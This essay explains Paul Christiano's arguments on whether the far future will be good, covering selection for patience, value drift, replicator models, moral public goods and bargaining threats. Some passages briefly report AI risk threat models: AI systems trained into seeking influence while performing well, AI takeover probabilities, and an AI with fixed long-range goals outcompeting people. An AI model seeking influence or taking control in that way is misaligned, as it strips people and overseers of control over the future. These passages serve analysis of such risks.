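# Paul Christiano on the values of the far future and the case against moral advocacy

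## What did Christiano ask about the far future, and why does altruism matter to his answer?

Paul Christiano wrote two linked essays about the far future on his blog, *Rational Altruist*. In *Why might the future be good?* (27 February 2013), he argued that most of the good in the future will come from people who deliberately try to make the world good, and that such people will probably gain influence over time. In *Against moral advocacy* (13 June 2013), he argued that trying to make lasting changes to what people value, which he called moral advocacy and some writers call values spreading, is a poor goal for an altruist even if it could succeed. Christiano later became known for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) introduces him as head of the Alignment Research Center, formerly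 head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and leader of alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent training models on human feedback.

### Two pictures of a good future

Christiano begins *Why might the future be good?* with two stories he often hears. In the bargaining picture, the people of the future lead morally valuable lives and want the best for themselves. They bargain and end up with a world that is good to live in, without anybody having to aim at the good of the whole. Christiano's values roughly match the sum of what everybody wants, so the result is good by his standards too. In the altruism picture, some people hold altruistic values, meaning preferences about how good the world is for others rather than about their own lives. They use whatever influence they have to make the world good.

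Someone who believes the bargaining picture has reason to keep society running smoothly, with effective governments, efficient markets, some way of making people pay for the harm they do to others, and people who know what really makes them happy and pursue it. Someone who believes the altruism picture has reason to work on what future people will value, strengthen those who share their values, and equip altruists to carry out their projects. Christiano says that many of his practical disagreements stem from this choice, and that people rarely discuss it seriously. He finds that when they do, the discussion tends to become a contest of political ideologies.

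A reader asked Christiano why he considered only the ways the future might go well. He answered that if a person's ability to influence something depends on how large that thing is, it helps to know what the large forces are. Someone who wants faster economic growth, for example, starts by asking what drives growth. Another commenter, timtyler, offered a third story, in which evolution simply tends towards goodness. Christiano replied that this doesn't explain why evolution would do so, which is the main thing to explain.

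On his account, which picture matters more depends on how much altruism there will be and on how much good altruists get out of their resources compared with everyone else. His argument about the amount of altruism rests on selection for patience, his claim that those who care most about the distant future come to have the most influence over it. The claim best fits a consequentialist agent, meaning a person, organisation or machine that chooses actions by reasoning back from the outcomes it wants, however distant. Value drift, a change in values from one generation or set of staff to the next that the earlier one did not choose, works against this selection because patient people may leave their influence to successors who want something else. Value lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can displace it, could end the process before the patient prevail.

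The values that prevail may also differ from Christiano's. He has some trust in reflection, which means thinking through one's values with more time and information and adopting the ones that still seem right. But he guesses that, judged by his own values, a future shaped by a mixture of humanity's long-term values would be perhaps ten times worse than one shaped by his.

Christiano ends up believing the altruism picture, but his advice sounds more like the bargaining one. He expects altruism to gain ground anyway, so he worries less about promoting it than about disruptions, the worst of which would be human extinction. Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Existential risk also includes the chance of permanently losing the ability to build a good future. Reducing extinction risk helps nearly everyone, whereas a campaign for one's own values can become a zero-sum contest,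 in which one side's gain is another's equal loss.

### Why a few altruists might create most of the value

Christiano concludes that altruistic preferences would be responsible for most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. He bases this on a comparison of altruistic and selfish resources that he calls "mostly vague hand-waving". He measures value by his own roughly aggregative values, on which a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good.

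Part of the claim doesn't depend on intuition. By altruistic standards, altruists should do at least as much good with a given amount of resources as any other group. If another group did better, the altruists could copy it. In Christiano's example, they could abandon altruism and become objectivists, followers of Ayn Rand's philosophy of self-interest. So altruists with 1% of the resources should produce at least 1% of the value. Two further considerations are needed to conclude that they would produce more than half of the value.

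One is population, because self-interested people may well create a world that is good for themselves but have little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to use resources efficiently for the sake of later generations. People who do not exist cannot bargain for these things. On aggregative values this is an enormous loss, since an empty region of space contains no happiness, even if its owner is content.

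Altruism also matters for what future minds are like, because self-interest gives nobody a reason to make sure that each new generation is capable of happiness. Christiano imagines one future in which nearly all resources support automated systems that experience nothing, and another full of minds that crave survival and feel no joy. Bargaining would not fix either one. The automated systems have no experiences to improve, and the joyless minds want survival, so they would never choose to change themselves, however skillfully they pursued their own interests.

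Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill reach a similar view in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which lists Christiano's post in its bibliography. They write that self-interest might lead people to improve their own lives without creating additional good ones. It might even lead them to create digital servants with poor or bad lives, if the servants were useful. They also write that if the fertility rate in the United States had never fallen below four children per woman, as it did in the late nineteenth century, the country would now have over a billion people, about three times the actual number. People choosing family size for ordinary personal reasons produced a much smaller population than an aggregative altruist would have wanted, though a factor of three is far less than the 1% claim requires.

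### The arithmetic

A simple formula gives what it needs. Suppose altruists hold a share *a* of all resources and create *k* times as much value per unit of resources as everyone else does. Count the value that others create from one unit as 1. The altruists then create *ak*, the others create 1 − *a*, and the altruists' part of the total is

*ak* / (*ak* + 1 − *a*).

This exceeds one half when *k* is greater than (1 − *a*)/*a*, so *k* must be above 9 if altruists have 10% of the resources and above 99 if they have 1%.

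| Altruists' share of resources | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

*Part of all value that altruists create*

Christiano says only that he suspects altruistic preferences create "many times more value" than self-interest does. Ten times would ordinarily count as "many times", but the 1% claim would then be false by a wide margin. He gives no figure for *k*, so his step from "many times" to 1% is intuition.

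### Could *k* really be that large?

*k* is a ratio, so it can be large either because altruists do very well or because everyone else does very badly. Most of Christiano's examples are of the second kind. In his view, systems that experience nothing create no value. If the other 99% of resources went entirely to such systems, *k* would be infinite even if the altruists were not especially good at creating value.

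The two considerations multiply. If altruists supported twenty times as many people per unit of resources, and each person were five times as well off, *k* would be 100. Neither number comes from evidence, but the example shows that the claim does not require a hundredfold difference in happiness.

Moorhouse and MacAskill generalize this idea in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each falling at random between 0 and 1. Each factor averages one half, so with five factors the average future has a value of about 0.03. Altruists who got all five exactly right would do 32 times as well as the average. With seven factors they would do 128 times as well, which exceeds the threshold of 99. But perfection would be hard to achieve, and even an outcome at the 99.9th percentile of the five-factor model has a value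 of only 0.48, which is about fifteen times the average and well below the threshold.

They also argue that value per unit of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that the best uses of resources are far better than almost all others. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers follow this pattern. For direct evidence, they cite a survey in which people compared their two most intense experiences, and over half reported that the top one was at least twice as intense as the second. This is weak evidence for a factor of 99, because it covers only remembered human experiences and not those of minds that someone might one day design. Fat tails are also a problem for altruists. If nearly all the value lies in a few uses of resources, altruists with a slightly mistaken idea of happiness will miss most of it, as everyone else will, and *k* will be large only for altruists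 whose idea of happiness is correct.

The most serious difficulty is that *k* compares altruists with the average of everyone else, so a few exceptions among the others can greatly lower it. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a person who wants 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as he wants 1,000. He is entirely selfish, but on aggregative values he does about as much good as an altruist. If people like him held a tenth of the non-altruists' resources, *k* would be at most 10, even if the rest of those resources produced nothing. The 1% claim holds only if the altruists' 1% of the world's resources produces more value than the other 99% combined. That is possible, but it is a strong assumption about people whose desires nobody can foresee.

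Trade also complicates the formula. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most selfish wants are easy to satisfy, while an aggregative altruist can always use more. In one example, people with common-sense values take the Milky Way, a smaller group of utilitarians takes all the other reachable galaxies, and both sides get nearly everything they wanted. Altruists who began with 1% would then finish with far more. They could also give others a few resources in exchange for treating digital minds well. This supports the spirit of Christiano's claim that a few altruists can matter enormously, but they would do so through a larger *a* or a better use of other people's resources. Trade works poorly if the others also want as much as they can get.

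### Views on which the claim fails

Christiano says his answer depends on his values. He mentions people who believe in a law of nature, or at least a guideline, that "productive people are morally valuable people". On that view, whatever beings flourish in a competitive economy are good to have around, and a future full of them is good whether or not anyone intended it. *k* would then be close to 1, and altruists with 1% of the resources would supply about 1% of the value. Christiano says he knows several people who think this and has a hard time sympathising with their ethics. He offers no argument against them beyond finding it implausible that productive beings must be happy, which won't persuade someone who doesn't think happiness is what matters.

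A person can care about happiness and still reject the 1% claim. The formula adds up value in proportion to resources, as aggregative values require. Suppose that additional happy people matter less and less as their number grows. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people living on Earth, or beyond it if they choose. If that is already close to the best possible future, altruists who fill distant galaxies add little to it, and bargaining may already have produced most of the value that could be achieved.

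*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* gives a more optimistic account of what happens when nobody tries very hard to be good. It argues that humans are generally lazy rather than evil, that the most efficient solutions to problems do not seem to involve suffering, and that better technology will therefore lead people away from suffering. Even if this is right, it gives Christiano only part of what he wants, because a universe of efficient machines that feel nothing would contain no suffering but would be worth nothing by aggregative standards.

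### How good would such a future be?

Altruists can create most of the value in a world that still falls far short of its potential. Compared with a world in which altruists hold everything, a world in which they hold a share *a* is worth *a* + (1 − *a*)/*k*. With *a* at 1% and *k* at 100, the world is worth about 2% as much, and the altruists supply half of that value. Raising *k* to 1,000 increases the altruists' portion of the value to 91% but lowers the world's relative worth to 1.1%.

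The 1% claim alone gives little reason for optimism. The larger *k* is, the closer the future's goodness comes to being proportional to the altruists' share of it, so a share that stayed at 1% would mean losing almost all of the future's potential value. Christiano's optimism must therefore come from his belief that the share will grow.

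## Does competition favour selfish people or patient ones?

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano says his median expectation is a future much more altruistic than the present. He rejects a familiar Darwinian argument, which holds that evolution made humans mostly selfish and that kindness survives only because people find it hard to fake. On this view, selection will eliminate kindness once it has more time and acts on machines and organisations with no inherited conscience. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, credits Carl Shulman with first making an argument like Christiano's, in 2012, and Christiano with elaborating it.

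### The selection argument

Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. The first would be foolish to start by making people happy while the second expands unchecked. She will instead gather resources, defend herself, perhaps join with others to contain her rival, and later use whatever share she has kept to make people happy. Both agents behave alike while they are competing, so competition favours neither. This argument assumes only that both care about the future and can plan for it.

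Christiano admits that history doesn't look like this, and he offers two explanations. The first is that animals, including humans, plan only locally. They have drives and habits that happen to lead to survival and reproduction. An animal that wants to breed will leave more descendants than one that wants to help others, because the helper doesn't work out that breeding now would let its kind help more later. Similarly, he thinks organisations that value growth for its own sake grow aggressively, while those that want it only as a means to other goals struggle to pursue it without compromising their values.

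The other explanation is value drift. Parents cannot choose their children's values. Someone who endows a foundation has the same problem, because the foundation can expand only by hiring, and new staff slowly pull it back towards the values of the people available for hire. Selection can act only on traits that pass reliably from one generation to the next, and long-range plans to do good have rarely been passed on that reliably.

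Both obstacles would shrink if people could build consequentialist agents and set their values directly, which Christiano thinks may be the most fundamental change that machine intelligence would bring. Selection would then stop penalising altruism. Christiano also expects selection to favour patience, because patient people will have the most say in what their successors are like. Patient investors save more and end up richer. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it. People who care what government looks like in a century will work towards that, while others spend their political influence on winning today. He allows that something might block this process indefinitely, but still calls it "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future".

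The example about children is the weakest of these. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik 2013) mentions two religious groups whose rules affected their numbers. The Catholic church prohibits birth control, and the Shakers forbade procreation. In both cases, selection acted on a rule about having children, which a group can hold without caring about the distant future.

There is a larger gap between patience and altruism. Christiano expects preferences about what happens to oneself to die out, at least on a narrow conception of personal identity. But Tomasik points out that egoists who expect themselves or their children to live for billions of years will care as much as any altruist about events millions of years away. Selection for patience would remove selfish people only to the extent that they are short-sighted, and a technology that ended ageing would weaken the link between selfishness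 and short-sightedness.

### How quickly patience pays

Two investors have no income except from their investments, which earn the same return. Both have logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, but one discounts the future at 1% a year and the other at 3%. Each does best by consuming a fraction of wealth equal to their discount rate, so their wealth grows at the return minus that rate. If the return is 5%, the patient investor's wealth grows at 4% a year and the other's at 2%.

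The gap is two percentage points whatever the return. If the patient investor starts with 1% of their combined wealth, the ratio of the two fortunes after *t* years is

(1/99) × *e*^(0.02*t*),

which reaches 1 when *t* is ln(99)/0.02, or about 230 years. She is still consuming only a third as much as the other investor at that point, and draws level in consumption around year 285. After a thousand years, the impatient investor has about one five-millionth of her wealth.

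Economists have long known a version of this result. Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), suggested that a society whose members discount the future at different rates would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Robert Becker proved a version in 1980. In his model the interest rate settles at the discount rate of the most patient household. At that rate everyone less patient prefers consuming now to saving, so they run down their wealth and end up living on their wages, while the most patient household comes to own all the capital.

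Becker's conditions are demanding. He assumes that households last forever, have fixed discount rates, cannot borrow against future wages and face no uncertainty, and that nobody taxes or confiscates what they own. Even then, the patient household ends up with all the capital but not all the income, and everyone else can still have some influence through wages or votes.

The investor example also depends on both investors earning equal returns. If the impatient investor earns two percentage points more, the patient one's share of their combined wealth never grows. This matters for another of Tomasik's objections, that consequentialist agents with short horizons can still be very strategic. Corporations and rich people already have strong influence over governments, and he doesn't see how attention to outcomes a million years away would help anyone displace them. Saving more could help patient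 agents do so, but only if these rivals have no other advantage that offsets their impatience.

To model value drift, suppose that each year a fixed fraction *d* of the patient group's wealth passes to heirs or managers who discount at 3% like everyone else, and that none flows the other way. If the group's growth advantage is *g*, its share of wealth tends towards 1 − *d*/*g*, or towards zero if *d* is at least as large as *g*.

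| Share leaking away each year | After 100 years | After 300 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 80% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 41% | 72% | 75% |
| 1% | 3% | 15% | 38% | 50% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

*Patient group's share of wealth, starting from 1%, with a growth advantage of two percentage points*

A leak of 2% a year is plausible. If every thirty years half of a patient family's wealth went to heirs who didn't share its patience, the leak would be about 2.3% a year, and patient people would slowly disappear. If four fifths stayed with patient heirs, patient people would end up with about 63% of all wealth. A patient investor who foresaw the leak would also have reason to spend sooner, which would reduce her advantage further. So Christiano's explanation of history fits the arithmetic quite well, and his forecast depends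 heavily on how faithfully future agents can pass on their values.

### Crawford's model

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, examines the argument with the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how the shares of competing groups change. If group *i* makes up a share *x*ᵢ of the population and propagates at rate *f*ᵢ, and the average rate is *f̄*, then

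d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

A group's share of the population rises whenever its growth rate is above the average. Crawford calls people who care strongly about the future "longtermists", everyone else "shorttermists", and longtermists who roughly share Christiano's values "aligned longtermists". If the model contains only aligned longtermists and shorttermists, and the longtermists' growth rate is always higher by some fixed amount, their share approaches 100%. The same equation applies to the investor example without the leak.

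One of Crawford's figures is wrong. He starts aligned longtermists at 1% of the population, gives them a 10% higher rate, and reports that they reach 5% within seven steps. Under his equation, the ratio of the two groups grows by a factor of *e*^0.1 at each step, so they take about 16.5 steps to reach 5% and have only 2% after seven. His figures for a 50% advantage, roughly 10% of the population after five steps and 60% after ten, are about right. The error makes growth in the favourable case look faster than it is, but it doesn't affect his criticisms.

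The main criticism is that people with terrible values can also care about the distant future. Crawford gives religious fundamentalists, Nazis and Maoists as examples. In his run with fanatics, aligned longtermists start at 1% of the population and propagate at a rate of 1.5, while fanatics start at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8. Shorttermists make up the other 98.8%, with a rate of 1. The aligned group grows quickly at first because nearly everyone else is a shorttermist. It peaks at about 20% after 8.4 steps, when fanatics already make up half the population, and is back to about 1% by step 20.

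With constant rates, the fastest-growing group always wins, however small it was at the start, so the result follows from giving fanatics the highest rate. Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead forever, but he finds it equally implausible that aligned longtermists would always stay ahead of every fanatical group. He also gives a run that supports Christiano's view. Aligned longtermists start at 5% and grow at a steady rate of 1.5, while the fanatical groups start at 9.5% each and take turns growing at a rate of 2, with the rest falling back to 0.8. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the aligned longtermists, but the longtermists eventually outnumber all the fanatical groups because their average rate over time is higher.

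We can't work out from the equation which average will be highest, because that depends on people. Impartial concern for others may have a wider natural appeal than fanaticism, and those who hold it may be closer to the frontier of technology, but Crawford doubts both defences. Fanatical movements have spread fast in times of fear, when a simple creed and a strong group identity attract people who feel alienated. Fanatics can also learn to use new technology. Influence also depends on more than numbers. Careful thinkers who cooperate may have more influence per person, but so may people who seize power ruthlessly and silence dissent.

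Crawford also doubts that patient people act more boldly than others. Longtermists who share Christiano's values are more sensitive to the stakes, more aware that their actions could backfire, and less certain that they would endorse their present values after further thought. This should make them hesitate before doing anything drastic or irreversible. Someone with only short-term aims may not hesitate, and can still change the distant future by reshaping institutions to suit himself.

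This objection is weaker against the investor than against the revolutionary. The patient investor doesn't need to be bold, because her money compounds if she leaves most of it alone for two centuries. Caution does her little harm, but it would do her a great deal of harm if somebody else got the chance to take control permanently. Crawford's point therefore matters most in the case of value lock-in, which his basic model leaves out.

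Even sole control by aligned longtermists would not satisfy him, because they might fail to give powerful AI systems their own values, later regret the values they gave them, or come into conflict with aliens. He concludes that nobody has a principled way to put precise probabilities on whether the future will be good. That seems stronger than his model supports, since uncertain growth rates are a reason for wide estimates, and people often make rough forecasts from them. But he is right that "patient people will win" is a different claim from "people like Christiano will win", and much easier to defend.

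### Can stable values survive competition?

Christiano also posted *Why might the future be good?* on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter identified three unstated assumptions in it. The first is that humans will build consequentialist agents with stable values before much more evolution takes place. The second is that humans will give these agents the altruistic values that people still have. The third is that the agents will outcompete, or at least survive alongside, rivals that plan less far ahead and let their values drift.

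Christiano agreed that he had not dealt with the short term, and that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He expected people to handle it, with a probability above 50% but "not probability 90%", because he thought everyone wants the same outcome and nobody could yet see the obstacles clearly enough to be confident that they were too hard. He was less worried about the third assumption. It seemed to him that a competitor that cannot reason about the future would be weak in the long run, and could win only through some irreversible victory such as killing everyone else.

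The commenter was not satisfied, and replied that many AI researchers seemed to prefer designs made of many heuristics with no clear long-range goal, perhaps because the researchers themselves didn't care much about long-range outcomes. The commenter added that the stable agents humans could build in time might be too inefficient to survive competition, even if one could last as a singleton, a single agency with no rivals.

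Christiano's reply doesn't fully answer this objection, because it compares agents that can plan with agents that can't. The harder comparison is between two capable planners, one of which gives up some growth to keep its values fixed. It might, for example, test each successor carefully or refuse useful changes to its own design. If these precautions slow its growth more than patience speeds it up, the less careful agent will outgrow it, even without killing anyone. Neither side in the exchange estimated how much growth the precautions would sacrifice.

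### Chosen by someone or by nobody

Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The historical example is the rise of agriculture, which happened without anyone deciding that humanity should farm. Farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased.

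Assadi imagines people copying and modifying digital workers to make them better at their jobs, until competition has changed what the workers want. In another scenario, settlers spreading through space lose every goal except making more settlers. Christiano's argument counters the second scenario, since settlers with other goals can expand just as hard and pursue those goals later. It is weaker against the first, because competition there changes the goals themselves.

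According to Assadi, any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Strong coordination among many independent actors could do the same, as when countries cooperated to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. Selection for patience is most useful in this last case, because a group would have to compete hard now, forgo consumption, and turn to what it values only once it was safe.

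If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability is at least

*P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given that) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage, given both).

Someone who puts each factor at 60% must accept a probability of at least 22%. Assadi gives no estimate and argues only that dismissing the possibility takes a specific set of very confident beliefs. That is a little too strong, because the bound falls below 1% for someone who thinks each condition has about a 79% chance of holding if the earlier ones fail. However, a world that has failed to form a government may well be one in which agreements of any kind are difficult, so the later factors could be larger than they look when considered separately. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* also lists evolutionary dynamics among the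 things that could stop people from converging on accurate moral views and acting on them.

AI could favour either selfish people or patient ones. Assadi notes that advanced systems might preserve complicated values indefinitely, since they needn't age or die and people could restore them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021) describes how Christiano would like people to use such systems to protect deliberation, the process of working out what they want by thinking, learning and talking with others. Competition tends to distort this process by rewarding people for becoming whoever can win and for adopting whatever ideas spread best. AI systems that reliably did what their users intended could compete on their behalf, leaving the users free to deliberate at their own pace. This is like the altruist's strategy of gathering resources first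 and doing good later, except that she delegates the gathering to AI. Christiano still worries that competitors could influence her through persuasion.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that the arrangement would last. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, consumers, soldiers and taxpayers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens, and each institution can put pressure on the others to rely less on people too. Humans could permanently lose their influence without a sudden takeover or any AI system trying to seize power. In Becker's model, impatient people at least keep their wages. If machines did all the work, there would be no wages, and owning capital would protect people only as long as governments respected their ownership.

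### How Christiano's view of the transition changed

In *My views on doom* (2023), Christiano estimated the risks of the transition to powerful AI, a stage his original essay had mostly skipped. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later one by smarter systems that those systems build. He also gave a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and warned that his numbers varied from day to day.

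That leaves a 54% chance of avoiding an irreversible mistake in that period, which is close to "above 50%, not 90%". The two questions differ, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, it suggests that the optimism of 2013 was always more about what happens after the transition than about the transition.

Christiano had already described how the transition might go wrong in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Training makes AI systems better at whatever people can measure, which may differ from what they want. Training may also favour systems that seek influence, since such systems have a reason to perform well in training whatever their other goals are.

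The ten years in Christiano's 2023 estimate are short compared with the 230 years the patient investor needs. A takeover would be the sort of irreversible victory he mentioned on LessWrong, except that the winner need not be bad at reasoning about the future. Selection for patience would favour an AI system that planned over very long periods and kept its goals fixed, and those goals might have nothing to do with anyone's happiness.

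## Would the values that win be good ones?

If people who care about the distant future do gain the most influence over it, much depends on what they want from it. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano expects selection to remove what people want for themselves in the near term, and he asks what other desires remain. He considers this an empirical question that he isn't well equipped to answer. He relies on his impressions, mostly of academics and intellectuals, and warns that these people may be unusual even in what they want for the long term.

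### What people want for the distant future

People seem to think about the far future in a special frame of mind that produces opinions others will praise. Those opinions therefore lean towards helping others, even when nobody will hold the speaker to account. Christiano grants that this could be called a bias, but he doesn't hold it against other people's altruism, because a similar process produced his own.

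A difficulty is that the far future won't be far away for the people who decide what happens in it. Someone who speaks generously about a galaxy nobody owns may feel differently once he owns it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives some reason for hope. Owners will never visit most galaxies, so what they can gain from deciding how to use those galaxies is mostly moral or ideological.

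Christiano also finds that people endorse the preferences they would have after reflection and dislike attempts to lock in hasty values, though they are often too sure of what they would conclude. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more doubtful in *Convergence and Compromise*. They suspect that most people would find the idea of reflecting on the good confusing, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see their more reflective selves as alien. Just as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, future people could tell AI advisers to reason within a religion without questioning it. Christiano's sample is a particular problem here because reflection is part of an academic's job.

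Many people care most about their own species, nation or family. Christiano thinks they are still influenced by fairness, and that few would want a large part of civilisation's resources for themselves. He sees their favouritism as a modest distortion of aggregative values, since wanting people with some morally irrelevant property to flourish is close to wanting people to flourish. The size of the distortion depends on how much value is lost by requiring that property. Filling a galaxy with only blue-eyed people would lose almost nothing from an aggregative altruist's perspective, but insisting on human-like minds could lose a lot because, as Forethought points out, other kinds of minds might experience more joy from the same resources.

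Finally, Christiano thinks people's concern tends to become more universal as they meet their basic needs and take more considerations into account. Discouragingly, Moorhouse and MacAskill report that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. But Christiano's claim was about how widely people care, and how much rich people give is only indirect evidence of that. It is more worrying that when concern widened in the past, the groups that suffered discrimination could protest, strike and persuade. Chickens can't, and designers could make digital minds that never complain.

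### The factor of ten

Christiano sympathises with many people's accounts of what they want for the future, even when they differ from his own, and would be surprised if moral preferences were very scattered. So he expects that if a mixture of humanity's long-term values shapes the future, and bargaining succeeds, the loss by his own standards would be a factor of ten. He thinks it would probably not reach a factor of a thousand.

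A world could be worth a tenth as much to Christiano either because people who share his values control 10% of the resources and everyone else creates nothing of value, or because nobody quite shares his values and the average plan is a tenth as good as his. A thousandfold loss would require people like him to have almost no influence and everyone else's plans to be almost worthless. The estimate is compatible with the 1% claim, which compared altruists with self-interested people, because he has already removed near-term self-interest from the mixture.

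MacAskill reached a similar number by different reasoning. He once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and *Convergence and Compromise* reports that he now puts it at 5–10%. His estimate accounts for the possibility of failed bargains and early lock-in, whereas Christiano assumes that bargaining succeeds. MacAskill is therefore probably the more optimistic of the two about what people value.

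Christiano also has reasons to mind the difference less. All of his values depend partly on accident, but he gives more weight to the parts that depend on it least. He is happier to accept a value that comes from his biological identity than one that comes from his childhood, and happier to accept either than one that comes from his current blood sugar. Other humans share much of his biology, fewer share his upbringing, and nobody shares his blood sugar at a given moment, so this ranking tends to favour values he has in common with other people.

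But a historical accident can shape a whole generation's values, and those values are still accidental even if everyone shares them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had had the industrial revolution, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Christiano's intuition therefore gives more support to the values humans would hold across many possible histories than to the ones they happen to hold now.

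He also has strong intuitions about reciprocity, which make him more supportive of his peers' values. Presumably he thinks people who would leave room for his values deserve some room for theirs. This gives him little reason to accommodate Crawford's fanatics, and none to accommodate beings that cannot return a favour. He doesn't say whether the factor of ten already includes these two intuitions.

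### Agreement, and trade without it

Moorhouse and MacAskill think people agree today largely because they want things that are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter both want to cure diseases. With far better technology, the first might aim for a uniform bliss with hardly any preferences left, which the second might consider worse than an ordinary life.

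They doubt that reflection would close such gaps. If there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there are no such facts, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same conclusion. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

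This challenges Christiano's view less than it appears to, because Moorhouse and MacAskill are asking whether the future will be mostly great, meaning that it achieves most of the value it could. A world worth a tenth of the best one would not be mostly great, but it would match Christiano's estimate exactly.

Forethought puts more hope in trade. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society that is both very blissful and very wise. Superintelligent negotiators could find such bargains and write unbreakable contracts. But such trade does little for people with linear values, like Christiano, for whom the value of an outcome rises in proportion to the resources devoted to it. If two groups with equal resources found a perfect compromise, each would get only twice what it could have achieved alone. Forethought notes that to gain a hundredfold,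 people would need a single good that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems.

### How people with a shared goal can neglect it

Another kind of trade suits linear values better. Christiano calls something a "moral public good" if many people want it for moral reasons but nobody wants it enough to pay for it alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* traces the idea to Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that we might all be willing to help relieve poverty provided everyone else did.

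Christiano gives the example of a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. A dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but a noble cares about each peasant only a millionth as much as about himself, so he values giving a dollar away at only one cent. A tax that takes a dollar from every noble raises $1,000 for the peasants, which he values at ten dollars, so every noble would vote for the tax even though none would donate.

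Forethought applies this to an example in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill his galaxy with simulations of himself or with a shared good, something everybody values, such as civilisations of happy people. To him, a galaxy of the shared good is worth 1, a galaxy of his own simulations is worth 1,000, and a galaxy of other people's simulations is worth nothing.

If all the owners use their galaxies to please themselves, each gets 1,000. If they all create the shared good, each gets 1,000,000. But if one owner pleases himself while the others create the shared good, he gets 999,999 from their galaxies and 1,000 from his own. His total is 1,000,999, which is 999 more than he would get by cooperating. Each owner gains 999 by pleasing himself whatever the others do, so no galaxy goes to the shared good, even though all million owners want it, and each ends up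 with 1,000.

Any group of more than a thousand owners could do better by pooling their galaxies than by acting separately, but each member would still prefer to let the others contribute. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes this temptation, but one person can block it by refusing. If only 90% have to sign, a single refusal can't block the contract, but each person can expect his own signature to make no difference. An owner who saw such a contract coming could even alter his own mind so that he no longer cared about the shared good, and then nobody would ask him to contribute. For these reasons, Forethought currently prefers governments that can tax people and spend the money on what they collectively value.

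In a second model, $100 trillion is available, and everyone values a dollar spent on a personal project 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic needs and comforts | Personal projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | nearly all | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

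*Spending in Forethought's model*

People acting together would spend either everything or nothing on the shared good. Even 4 billion of them would spend nothing, because each prefers a personal project by a factor of 5 billion, which is more than the number of people cooperating.

Other preferences give other results. Forethought observes that people today rarely give a larger share of their income when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought. If future people also devote a fixed share of their resources to shared goals, coordination won't change how much they give. If that share is a tenth, the shared good would get about a tenth of what it could have had. People may also pool their resources for something narrower. A nationalist who values his nation's benefit a hundred times as much as the universal good does better by joining a billion compatriots than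 by joining all 10 billion people. The shared goal might also be bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

Christiano's condition that bargaining succeeds therefore matters a great deal. If only the shared good has value by his standards, galaxy owners with the same values create either everything he could want or nothing he values, depending on whether they reach a bargain.

### Threats and beings left out

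People who can bargain can also make threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, and whatever he does, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

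Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that, without threats, compromise would produce a mostly great future on every kind of moral view except linear ones. If people use even a small but meaningful fraction of all resources to carry out threats, the outlook stays good only on views where value has an upper limit, goods and bads go into one total, and bads don't weigh much more heavily than goods.

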